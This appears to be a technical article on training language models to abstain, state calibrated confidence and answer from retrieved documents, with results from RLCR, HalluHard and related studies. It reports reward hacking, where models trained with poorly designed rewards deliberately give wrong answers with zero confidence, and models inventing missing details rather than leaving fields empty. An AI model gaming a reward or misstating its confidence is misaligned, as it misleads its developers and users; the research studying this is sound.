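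The index gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate, but the hallucination part still discourages careless guessing, especially by models that know a lot. The model with 60 right answers, 8 wrong and 32 abstentions gets 6 points for accuracy and 4 for its low hallucination rate. If it guesses on 10 of the questions it had abstained on and gets 5 right, its points for accuracy rise to 6.5, but its points for hallucination rate fall to 3.1, so its total drops from 10 to 9.6. It has to get about seven of the ten right to break even. A weaker model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 abstentions needs only about five.

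It is still a small part of one ranking, and the 69% rate of the most accurate model suggests that developers can lead on accuracy without training their models to abstain. Stricter grading can also fail to discourage guessing. In a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for an otherwise perfect document that contains a serious hallucination. But a document that leaves out required content also gets no credit, so a model that invents the content scores no worse than one that omits it.

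### Confident errors, new subjects and later training

With a fixed penalty for wrong answers, a model scores best by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. This removes the scoring incentive to guess below the threshold, but the model can still have gaps in its knowledge and make confident mistakes. How well it applies the threshold depends on how accurately it can judge its chance of being right. A reward with only three values, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, gives it little information about that, because a wrong answer receives the same penalty whether the model was 51% or 99% sure.

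The gains can carry over to new questions, but not always. Wei and colleagues trained their model only on CRAG, yet its errors on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell from 16.3% to 12.7% while its accuracy rose slightly. The model fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the same problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Gao and colleagues' version of the fixed reward cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while with KARL it fell only to 62.5%. All these results come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with short answers. Neither method gives partial credit for a long answer that is partly right.

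Unlike the consistency check, this training requires no extra system when people use the model. But later training may stop the model from abstaining. Developers often finish with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where the usual reward is binary. In both studies, a binary reward removed nearly all abstention from small models. A developer should measure abstention again after the last stage of training, or include some questions with a penalty for wrong answers in every stage.

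## Rewards for accurate statements of confidence

Penalties for wrong guesses teach a model when to answer, but users also need to know how sure the model is so they can decide whether to check its answer. Developers can train a model to state its confidence as a number and reward it for numbers that match how often its answers are correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence less accurate. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training but not after. A likely cause is the change of objective. The next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. This is why the loss in the Australian example was lowest for a model that gave Canberra its 70% share. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss, but preference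 training replaces it with one that lacks this property. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, was significantly miscalibrated after training with DPO. The base model and a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

Developers now publish little about how well their models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none of them. Most public evidence therefore comes from outside tests of slightly older models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked several models for their confidence on SimpleQA. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured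 calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. GPT-5 had an error of 0.10, or 10 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.20 when it reasoned first, and Grok 4 had 0.31. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct answers of the four (54.5%) but had an error of 0.45, about what a model with that accuracy would get by claiming near-certainty every time.

### The reward behind RLCR

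Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q².

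| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. A model that states its confidence accurately has an expected reward of p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to Canberra being the capital of Australia and 30% to Sydney. Its expected reward is 0.49 for answering "Canberra" with 70% confidence, 0.40 for "Canberra" with 100% confidence, and 0.09 for "Sydney" with 30% confidence.

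### When wrong answers pay better

Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. The logarithmic score, which the next-token loss uses, would give 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right that reports this honestly expects

0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.7 = −0.31

The model could instead deliberately give a wrong answer and state zero confidence, which earns log 1, or 0. The table compares the expected reward of an honest answer under three rules, all of which give this strategy a reward of 0.

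| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the log score of the stated confidence, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer can expect a higher reward for giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Replacing the log score with a doubled squared-error penalty creates the same problem below 50%.

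Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. The main condition is that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under RLCR, a right answer always earns 2q more, where q is the stated confidence. Under the log score, a right answer given with 10% confidence earns −1.30, which is less than the −0.11 for a wrong one.

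The model must also earn the highest expected reward by stating its actual confidence. This requires that a small increase in stated confidence from q add q/(1 − q) times as much to the loss from a wrong answer as to the gain from a right one. The same ratio is the penalty that sets an abstention threshold at q, so a good confidence reward applies the corresponding penalty at every level of confidence.

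Tan and colleagues then trained small models with different rewards to see whether hacking happens in practice. One set of questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
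| Minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, where giving up increases the model's reward the most. Both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematical problems. They did little harm on the original questions with no paragraphs removed, which the model got right about 66% of the time.

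Some of the hacked answers were "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a developer might welcome as abstention. The doubled squared error has the same 50% break-even point as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. But the models also abstained on problems they could usually have solved. When rewarded only for correctness, they had got 53% of the easier mathematical problems right.

Calibration figures alone would not reveal this failure. In an artificial guessing game, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. Its calibration error and accuracy were both zero.

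A developer can still use the log score by reducing its weight and limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be, which preserved accuracy in tests by Tan and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also designed a reward that gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets their conditions and penalises overconfidence far more than RLCR does, with a loss of 3.6 instead of 0.98 for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence. That might suit medical advice, but accuracy on the easier mathematical problems fell from 53% to 33% with this reward. The proof applies to the best-scoring model, which training may not produce.

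### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model had to notice when information was missing. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence figure. The researchers then tested it on HotpotQA with both necessary paragraphs present and on six other sets of questions.

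| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The second model came close on HotpotQA but costs twice as much to run. RLCR also did better than training with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model trained that way had a calibration error of 0.31 when the researchers later asked it for a confidence figure.

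Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the model trained with a binary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09, and its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 249.

One test question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with a binary reward gave another name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, after noting that the name was not well known in the field. The low confidence lets a user or a program see that the answer is doubtful.

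### Averaging over penalty thresholds

Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, arrived at the same reward in a different way. They first tried varying a 4-billion-parameter model's penalty for wrong answers from question to question and stating the matching confidence threshold in the prompt. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

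They then had the model state its confidence and let the system apply the thresholds afterwards. At a threshold t, the system gives the answer if the confidence is at least t and otherwise abstains. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and an abstention earns 2t − 1. The training reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

For example, a system that states 70% confidence answers at 70% of the thresholds and abstains at the other 30%, which run from 0.7 to 1. Abstaining at those thresholds earns 0.7 on average. A right answer therefore earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and a wrong one earns 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.49. These are the RLCR rewards. A developer who expects very cautious or very tolerant users can give their thresholds more weight in the average, and the result is still a proper scoring rule.

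The researchers trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Calibration error was 0.56 with a binary reward and 0.18 with the confidence reward, and accuracy was 36.1% and 39.5% respectively. GPT-5 had a similar calibration error, 0.16, and solved 68% of the problems. The critic, an extra network that one common training algorithm uses to predict the reward, had an even lower error, 0.06. Using the critic requires no confidence reward, but the developer has to keep running it after training.

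### New subjects

Averages over several tests conceal how unevenly calibration carries over. The next table breaks down Damani and colleagues' six other tests.

| Test | Subject | RLCR: right | Binary reward: calibration error | RLCR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
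| GSM8K | School mathematics | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

RLCR did best on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. If it was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. The model seems to have carried over some ability to recognize hard questions, along with a habit of stating middling confidence. The binary-reward model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it stated high confidence on everything and the test was easy.

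The results were similar when Wu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. Calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which they compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. But their model was right on only 6% of the questions, so it was still far too confident. They describe calibration as a skill that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge. The rise in AUC from 0.56 to 0.70 supports that claim better than the drop in calibration error does. AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

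In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to improve on this by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the squared gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it grows with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. They trained the models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of questions about other subjects.

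| Model | Method | Right | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones under either method (AUC 0.54). The lower calibration error may just reflect lower confidence overall, which the reward encourages. If both parts of the extra penalty have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores best by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. The penalty helps an overconfident model, but it removes RLCR's guarantee that a model scores best by stating its actual chance of being right.

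Developers can also train models to state their confidence accurately without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer a question, then takes the probability the model assigns to each confidence figure from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error of these figures, weighted by their probabilities. Because it applies to the confidence figure after the answer is complete, it doesn't directly reward a worse answer. After training on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on that dataset and from 0.38 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA, so the model became less confident on questions about popular misconceptions. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were much weaker, with an error of 0.42 even on HotpotQA.

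### Long answers

A single confidence figure gives little information about an answer that contains many claims. Wu and colleagues had their model state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, although they could grade only the final result. To compute the reward, they combined the confidences for the steps into one figure by taking either their product or the lowest one.

The product can hide overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% confidence each give a product of 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, but 80% may be far too high for the steps that contain the mistakes. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, the model can reach 11% only by giving some step 11%, which encourages it to find the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging each step, the AUC for individual steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 with the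 lowest confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.31 with the product and 0.26 with the lowest confidence.

This relies on one bad step usually ruining a solution. A biography has no final result that a false date would make wrong, so a developer would have to check each claim individually and would face the same difficulties as in ranking answers by accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes calibration for open-ended writing as unsolved, because there is no agreed definition of either confidence or correctness for a long answer.

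Some questions need several short answers rather than one long one. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists of three answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases that often had several acceptable diagnoses, the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the list model's first choice was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

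### Why calibrated confidence does not force errors

RLCR is consistent with the theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate, because the two involve different kinds of calibration. The theorem applies to models that generate text with probabilities matching the training text. RLCR trains a model to state how confident it is in an answer, and that confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct.

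A birthday missing from the training text shows the difference between calibrated generation and calibrated confidence. A model with calibrated generation names a date whenever writers would, and the date is wrong 364 times in 365. If the model adds that it is 0.3% sure, its confidence is calibrated too. The system can then withhold every answer with a confidence below, say, 50%. This prevents false statements about the birthday and leaves the confidence figures as accurate as before. But generation is no longer calibrated, because the system names dates less often than writers do.

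RLCR alone does not make the model withhold the guess. A guess at the birthday with an honestly stated confidence of 1/365 has an expected reward of (1/365)², or about 0.0000075, which is only marginally more than the 0 earned by "I don't know" with zero confidence. To reduce the error rate, a developer has to add a rule for low-confidence answers or rely on users to take the stated confidence seriously.

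### What the figure leaves out

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still state confidence figures that don help a user pick out the wrong answers. For example, it could state 70% on every question and be right on 70% of them. The RLCR reward discourages this. Suppose the model is certain to be right on half of the questions and has a 40% chance on the others. Its average reward is 0.49 if it always states 70%, and 0.58 if it states 100% on the first group and 40% on the second.

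By contrast, a model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the confidence of small GPT-5 models when labelling texts. On a set of humorous headlines, a simple correction fitted to 1,000 examples cut GPT-5-nano's calibration error from 0.27 to 0.008. But its average squared error fell only to 0.233, slightly below the 0.25 that a model would get by always stating 50%. Developers should therefore report the squared error or the AUC alongside calibration error.

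The accuracy of the stated confidence also depends on the grading, because in training p is the chance that the grader will accept the answer. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the answer key has "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, which counts as wrong because the grading requires an exact match. A model trained on such questions learns how often its wording will match the key. Similarly, if the key contains a popular misconception, the best-scoring model gives the misconception with high confidence.

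When the grading is sound, a model scores best by giving its most likely answer with an honest estimate of the chance that it is correct, so it gains nothing by presenting a guess as a fact. The reward doesn't teach the model facts it lacks. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence estimates are more accurate than those of a model trained only for correctness, but they are still often wrong by 20 percentage points or more. A developer should check them on questions from the intended use, including some that are much easier and some that are much harder than the training questions.

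The trained model can state its confidence without a second system, though its responses are somewhat longer. A later round of training on correctness alone could make it overconfident again, since training with a binary reward raised the calibration error on other subjects from 0.40 to 0.46 in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Keeping the confidence term in every training round that grades answers would avoid this, with little extra work because the grades are already available.

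## Answering from retrieved documents

A model that states its confidence accurately can report that it has no information about when someone was born, but it still can't give the date. If the system finds an obituary and adds it to the prompt, the model only has to copy the date. Most retrieval systems fetch documents when the model answers, which gives it more information without changing what its training rewarded. A developer can also fetch documents during training and use them to check the model's answers. This changes the reward, and the trained model can then answer without any documents.

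### How a system looks something up

A typical system takes four steps:

1. The model, or a separate program, turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine compares the query with an index of passages, by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and returns the closest few.
3. The system adds these passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

The name "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. They trained a search component and a language model together on questions with known answers. One version of their system calculated the probability of an answer as

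P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

summed over the retrieved passages. Suppose the search component gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the right answer has a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The total is 0.66. The loss is minus the logarithm of this total, so it is still the next-token loss. Training gives more weight to passages that make the recorded answer more probable, whether or not those passages are accurate.

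A model tends to follow a passage in its prompt because the documents it was trained on are usually consistent. If the first line of a biography gives a date of birth, a later mention will probably give the same date, so copying it lowers the training loss. The model therefore tends to copy a date from the passage even when the date is wrong.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also used retrieved text to help people rate answers. WebGPT searched the web through a text-only browser, copied quotations and wrote an answer citing them. GopherCite supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters could then check an answer against its quotations without doing their own research, which partly solves the problem of raters approving answers they can't check. But a quotation can support a false answer. For example, an advertising slogan would support the answer that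 an energy drink gives you wings.

### Which step causes the errors

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model reads it correctly in 95% of those cases. For the other 10% of questions, the model answers from memory and is right 40% of the time. The model therefore misreads the passage on 4.5% of all questions and answers from memory incorrectly on 6%, for a total error rate of 10.5%. More than half of the errors come from the 10% of questions answered from memory. The table shows how different changes would affect the error rate.

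| Change to the system | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Search finds the passage 95% of the time | 92.3% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Model misreads half as often | 91.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Model abstains when the passage is missing | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| No search | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Abstaining removes the most errors. It gives up 4 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than two thirds of a point. Abstaining is difficult because a search engine nearly always returns something, and the model has to detect that none of the passages answers the question.

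Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that early commercial legal research tools hallucinated on at least one in six test queries. Some providers had promised "hallucination-free" citations because their tools answered from a database of legal documents. In an earlier study by the same researchers, general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries.

### Search and citations in HalluHard

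Leading models now make few errors with search on subjects the web covers well. On three tests of long factual answers, OpenAI reports hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for GPT-5 and other models of its time with browsing on. With browsing off, the rates were 0.8% to 37.7%, although OpenAI's chart for that setting includes two more models.

Obscure subjects are much harder. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote or collected 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. The instructions required a citation for every factual claim.

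A judging system then took up to five claims from each answer on the first three subjects, looked up the cited source and read its full text where possible. A claim failed if the source didn't exist, if its details were wrong or if it didn't support the claim. For programming, the judge failed a whole answer if it contained an invented package, import or function. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, the judge's decisions about whether the source supported the claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

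The table shows failure rates without web search and then with it.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. The two small increases are probably within the margin of error. The rates count a true claim as a failure if its citation doesn't support it, so they are not error rates in the usual sense. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

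#### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong in answers about research papers. Subtracting that rate from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

| Model | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
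| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, both models nearly stopped inventing references. But about half of GPT's real citations, and about a quarter of Claude's, still didn't support the claim. These errors are harder to spot because a reader who follows the link finds a real paper on the right subject. For example, one answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

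Many of these failures may have occurred because the models cited papers after seeing only a short extract. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them. A developer could reduce these failures by giving the model full texts, or by having it cite only passages it has opened.

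Just as a model can copy a mistake from a retrieved page, it can copy one from its own earlier answers, which are part of its prompt. Failure rates rose in later answers on the three subjects that required citations, and 3–20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later.

### Wrong and planted sources

A model that reports its documents accurately also repeats their errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. The chatbots that did so after publication either didn't find Full Fact's accurate page or didn't rely on it.

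The results were better on established civic questions, such as those about voter ID and asylum support. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. One likely reason for the difference is that official pages cover these subjects, while a new rumour may spread for days before anyone corrects it.

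The chatbots' recurring mistakes on these questions were subtler. Some presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model can make either mistake while copying an accurate document. A page saying that patients pay for prescriptions is right for England but wrong for Scotland, where prescriptions are free. To catch these mistakes, a developer has to check a source's date and scope as well as its accuracy.

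Someone can also plant a page for models to find. AIR Research Lab, part of a security company, sent 4,719 ordinary programming queries to eight search services that AI agents use. Every service returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8% to 2.2% of searches (Faisal, 2026, *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*). If searches were independent, an agent that made 50 of them would have a 33% to 67% chance of receiving some. The test shows that harmful pages get through to models in ordinary use, but it did not measure whether agents acted on them, and malicious content is not necessarily false.

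*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found little sign that models give less weight to unreliable sources. Until that improves, a developer who needs protection from planted pages has to restrict which sites the system searches.

### When documents and memory disagree

A retrieved passage may contradict what the model learned in pretraining, and no fixed rule determines which to follow. If the model's memory of obscure facts is right 40% of the time and the documents are right 95% of the time, it should follow the documents. But if a web page lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model should still answer Canberra. The choice also depends on the task. A model that answers questions from a company's handbook should report what is in the handbook, even where the handbook is wrong.

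A developer can rarely tell from the final answer whether the model used the retrieved passage or its memory. The developer can find out, and locate most other faults, by changing one step at a time.

| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Put the right passage into the prompt by hand | The error disappears | The search missed the passage |
| Look for the claim in the cited passage | It isn't there | The model misread the passage or answered from memory |
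| Change the fact in the passage | The answer stays the same | The model answered from memory |
| Delete the fact from the passage | The model still gives an answer | The model guessed or answered from memory |
| Compare the passage with an independent source | They disagree | The source is wrong, outdated or planted |

### Answers that no document contains

Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* (2026), which comes from an online marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, applies the test of deleting a fact to current models. It asked the models to extract details from pairs of web pages that differed in one row, so that only one page of each pair contained the answer. Both pages also contained a decoy. For example, a page without the author's name might still name its fact-checker.

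On the pages without the answer, 16 models filled in the missing detail 70.7% of the time on average. When the instructions also told them to leave missing fields empty and not guess, the rate fell to 20.2%. GPT-6 Luna went from filling in the detail on 25 of 36 pages to 5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 to 1. The large drop suggests the models could often tell that the answer was missing but filled the field anyway, much as models guess on tests that don't mention a penalty.

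These rates cover only pages where the answer was missing, so a model that left every field empty would score perfectly. A developer who repeats the test should also count how many answers the model finds on the complete pages. Each model also had only one run.

Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little known and others invented. Models were more likely to abstain when the work was invented. The researchers suggest that a little-known work leaves some trace in the training text, which makes models more likely to guess. That would fit the results on familiar names, where partial recognition stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from declining to answer. Guessing about obscure works is a problem for systems in which the model decides when to search, because the model may not search for the facts it most needs to look up.

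### Retrieved evidence as a training reward

Searching costs time and money, and not every system can do it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used retrieved documents to train models that then answer from memory. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, as follows:

1. They collected real user requests that call for facts. For each one, they searched the web with a reference answer and stored up to ten pages, dropping any request with fewer than three.
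2. The model writes several answers to a request.
3. A search of the stored pages picks the eight passages most relevant to each answer.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with those passages. The answer earns 1 if no part of it contradicts them and 0 otherwise.
5. The GRPO algorithm updates the model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It gives "I don't know" the full point, unlike the binary rewards that stop models from abstaining. The table compares it with other training methods for Qwen3-8B. The first two tests count false claims in long answers, and the next two count wrong answers to short questions when the model may abstain. In AlpacaEval, another model judges the general quality of answers.

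| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

The new reward led to the fewest errors on every test, with little loss of general quality. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model left out were mostly false.

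The gain on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, came from abstaining. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions and got about 18% right, compared with about 20% before training. Per 100 questions, it gave about 2 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. When instructed to guess, it got 20.6% right, almost the same as the original model's 20.2%, so training had taught it when to abstain but had added no facts. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the trained model would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

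#### Why an all-or-nothing reward helps

A model can raise its share of supported claims without removing any errors. If 17 of 20 claims are right, adding 20 trivial but true ones raises the share from 85% to 92.5%. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained to maximize this share wrote vaguer answers, which explains its low AlpacaEval score. Under the binary reward, the three false claims keep the score at 0 however many true ones the model adds. The comparison may be unfair to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, whose extra reward terms should discourage such padding.

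Rewarding general quality did not improve accuracy either. Training on a second model's 0-to-10 ratings of overall answer quality raised the average rate of false claims on the two long-answer tests from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1.

#### What the reward leaves open

The binary reward gives a right answer and an abstention the same score, so the expected reward for answering is never higher than for abstaining. At 90% confidence, the expected reward is 0.9 for answering and 1 for "I don't know". This is equivalent to a penalty with a confidence threshold of 100%. The reward also favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 77% chance of receiving the reward, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance.

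The model therefore stays informative because of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In one comparison, a weak penalty led to very short, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%. A developer who changes the penalty or trains for longer should watch the length of answers and the number of correct claims, because the rate of false claims will look better as the model says less.

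A false claim also earns the point if the stored passages don't mention the subject. If none of them gives a person's birthday, a wrong date doesn't contradict them and earns as much as "I don't know". So the reward does least to discourage guessing about facts missing from the passages. If the passages share a misconception, the reward favours repeating it and penalises a correction.

Qwen3-32B checked answers during training, but a different model checked the long answers in the evaluation, and PopQA and GPQA have answer keys. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting Qwen3-32B's mistakes. But the tested models have 4 and 8 billion parameters and hold far fewer facts than the leading models, so they had more false claims to leave out.

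### When search is switched off

If we add documents to the prompt but keep the same training objective, the ideal model writes what people would write with those documents in front of them. It is truthful if the search finds an accurate passage that answers the question, and otherwise it still guesses. With the binary retrieval-augmented reward, the ideal model makes no claim that the stored pages contradict, but it can do this by making no claims at all.

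Retrieval carries over to any subject the documents cover, including events after the model's training. This is its great advantage over fine-tuning, but HalluHard suggests the benefit varies by subject and model, so developers should test it on the kinds of documents their users will need. Abstention learned from the binary reward also carried over to a different kind of task. Chen and colleagues trained on requests from ordinary conversations, and errors still fell on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. Scores on mathematics and programming barely changed.

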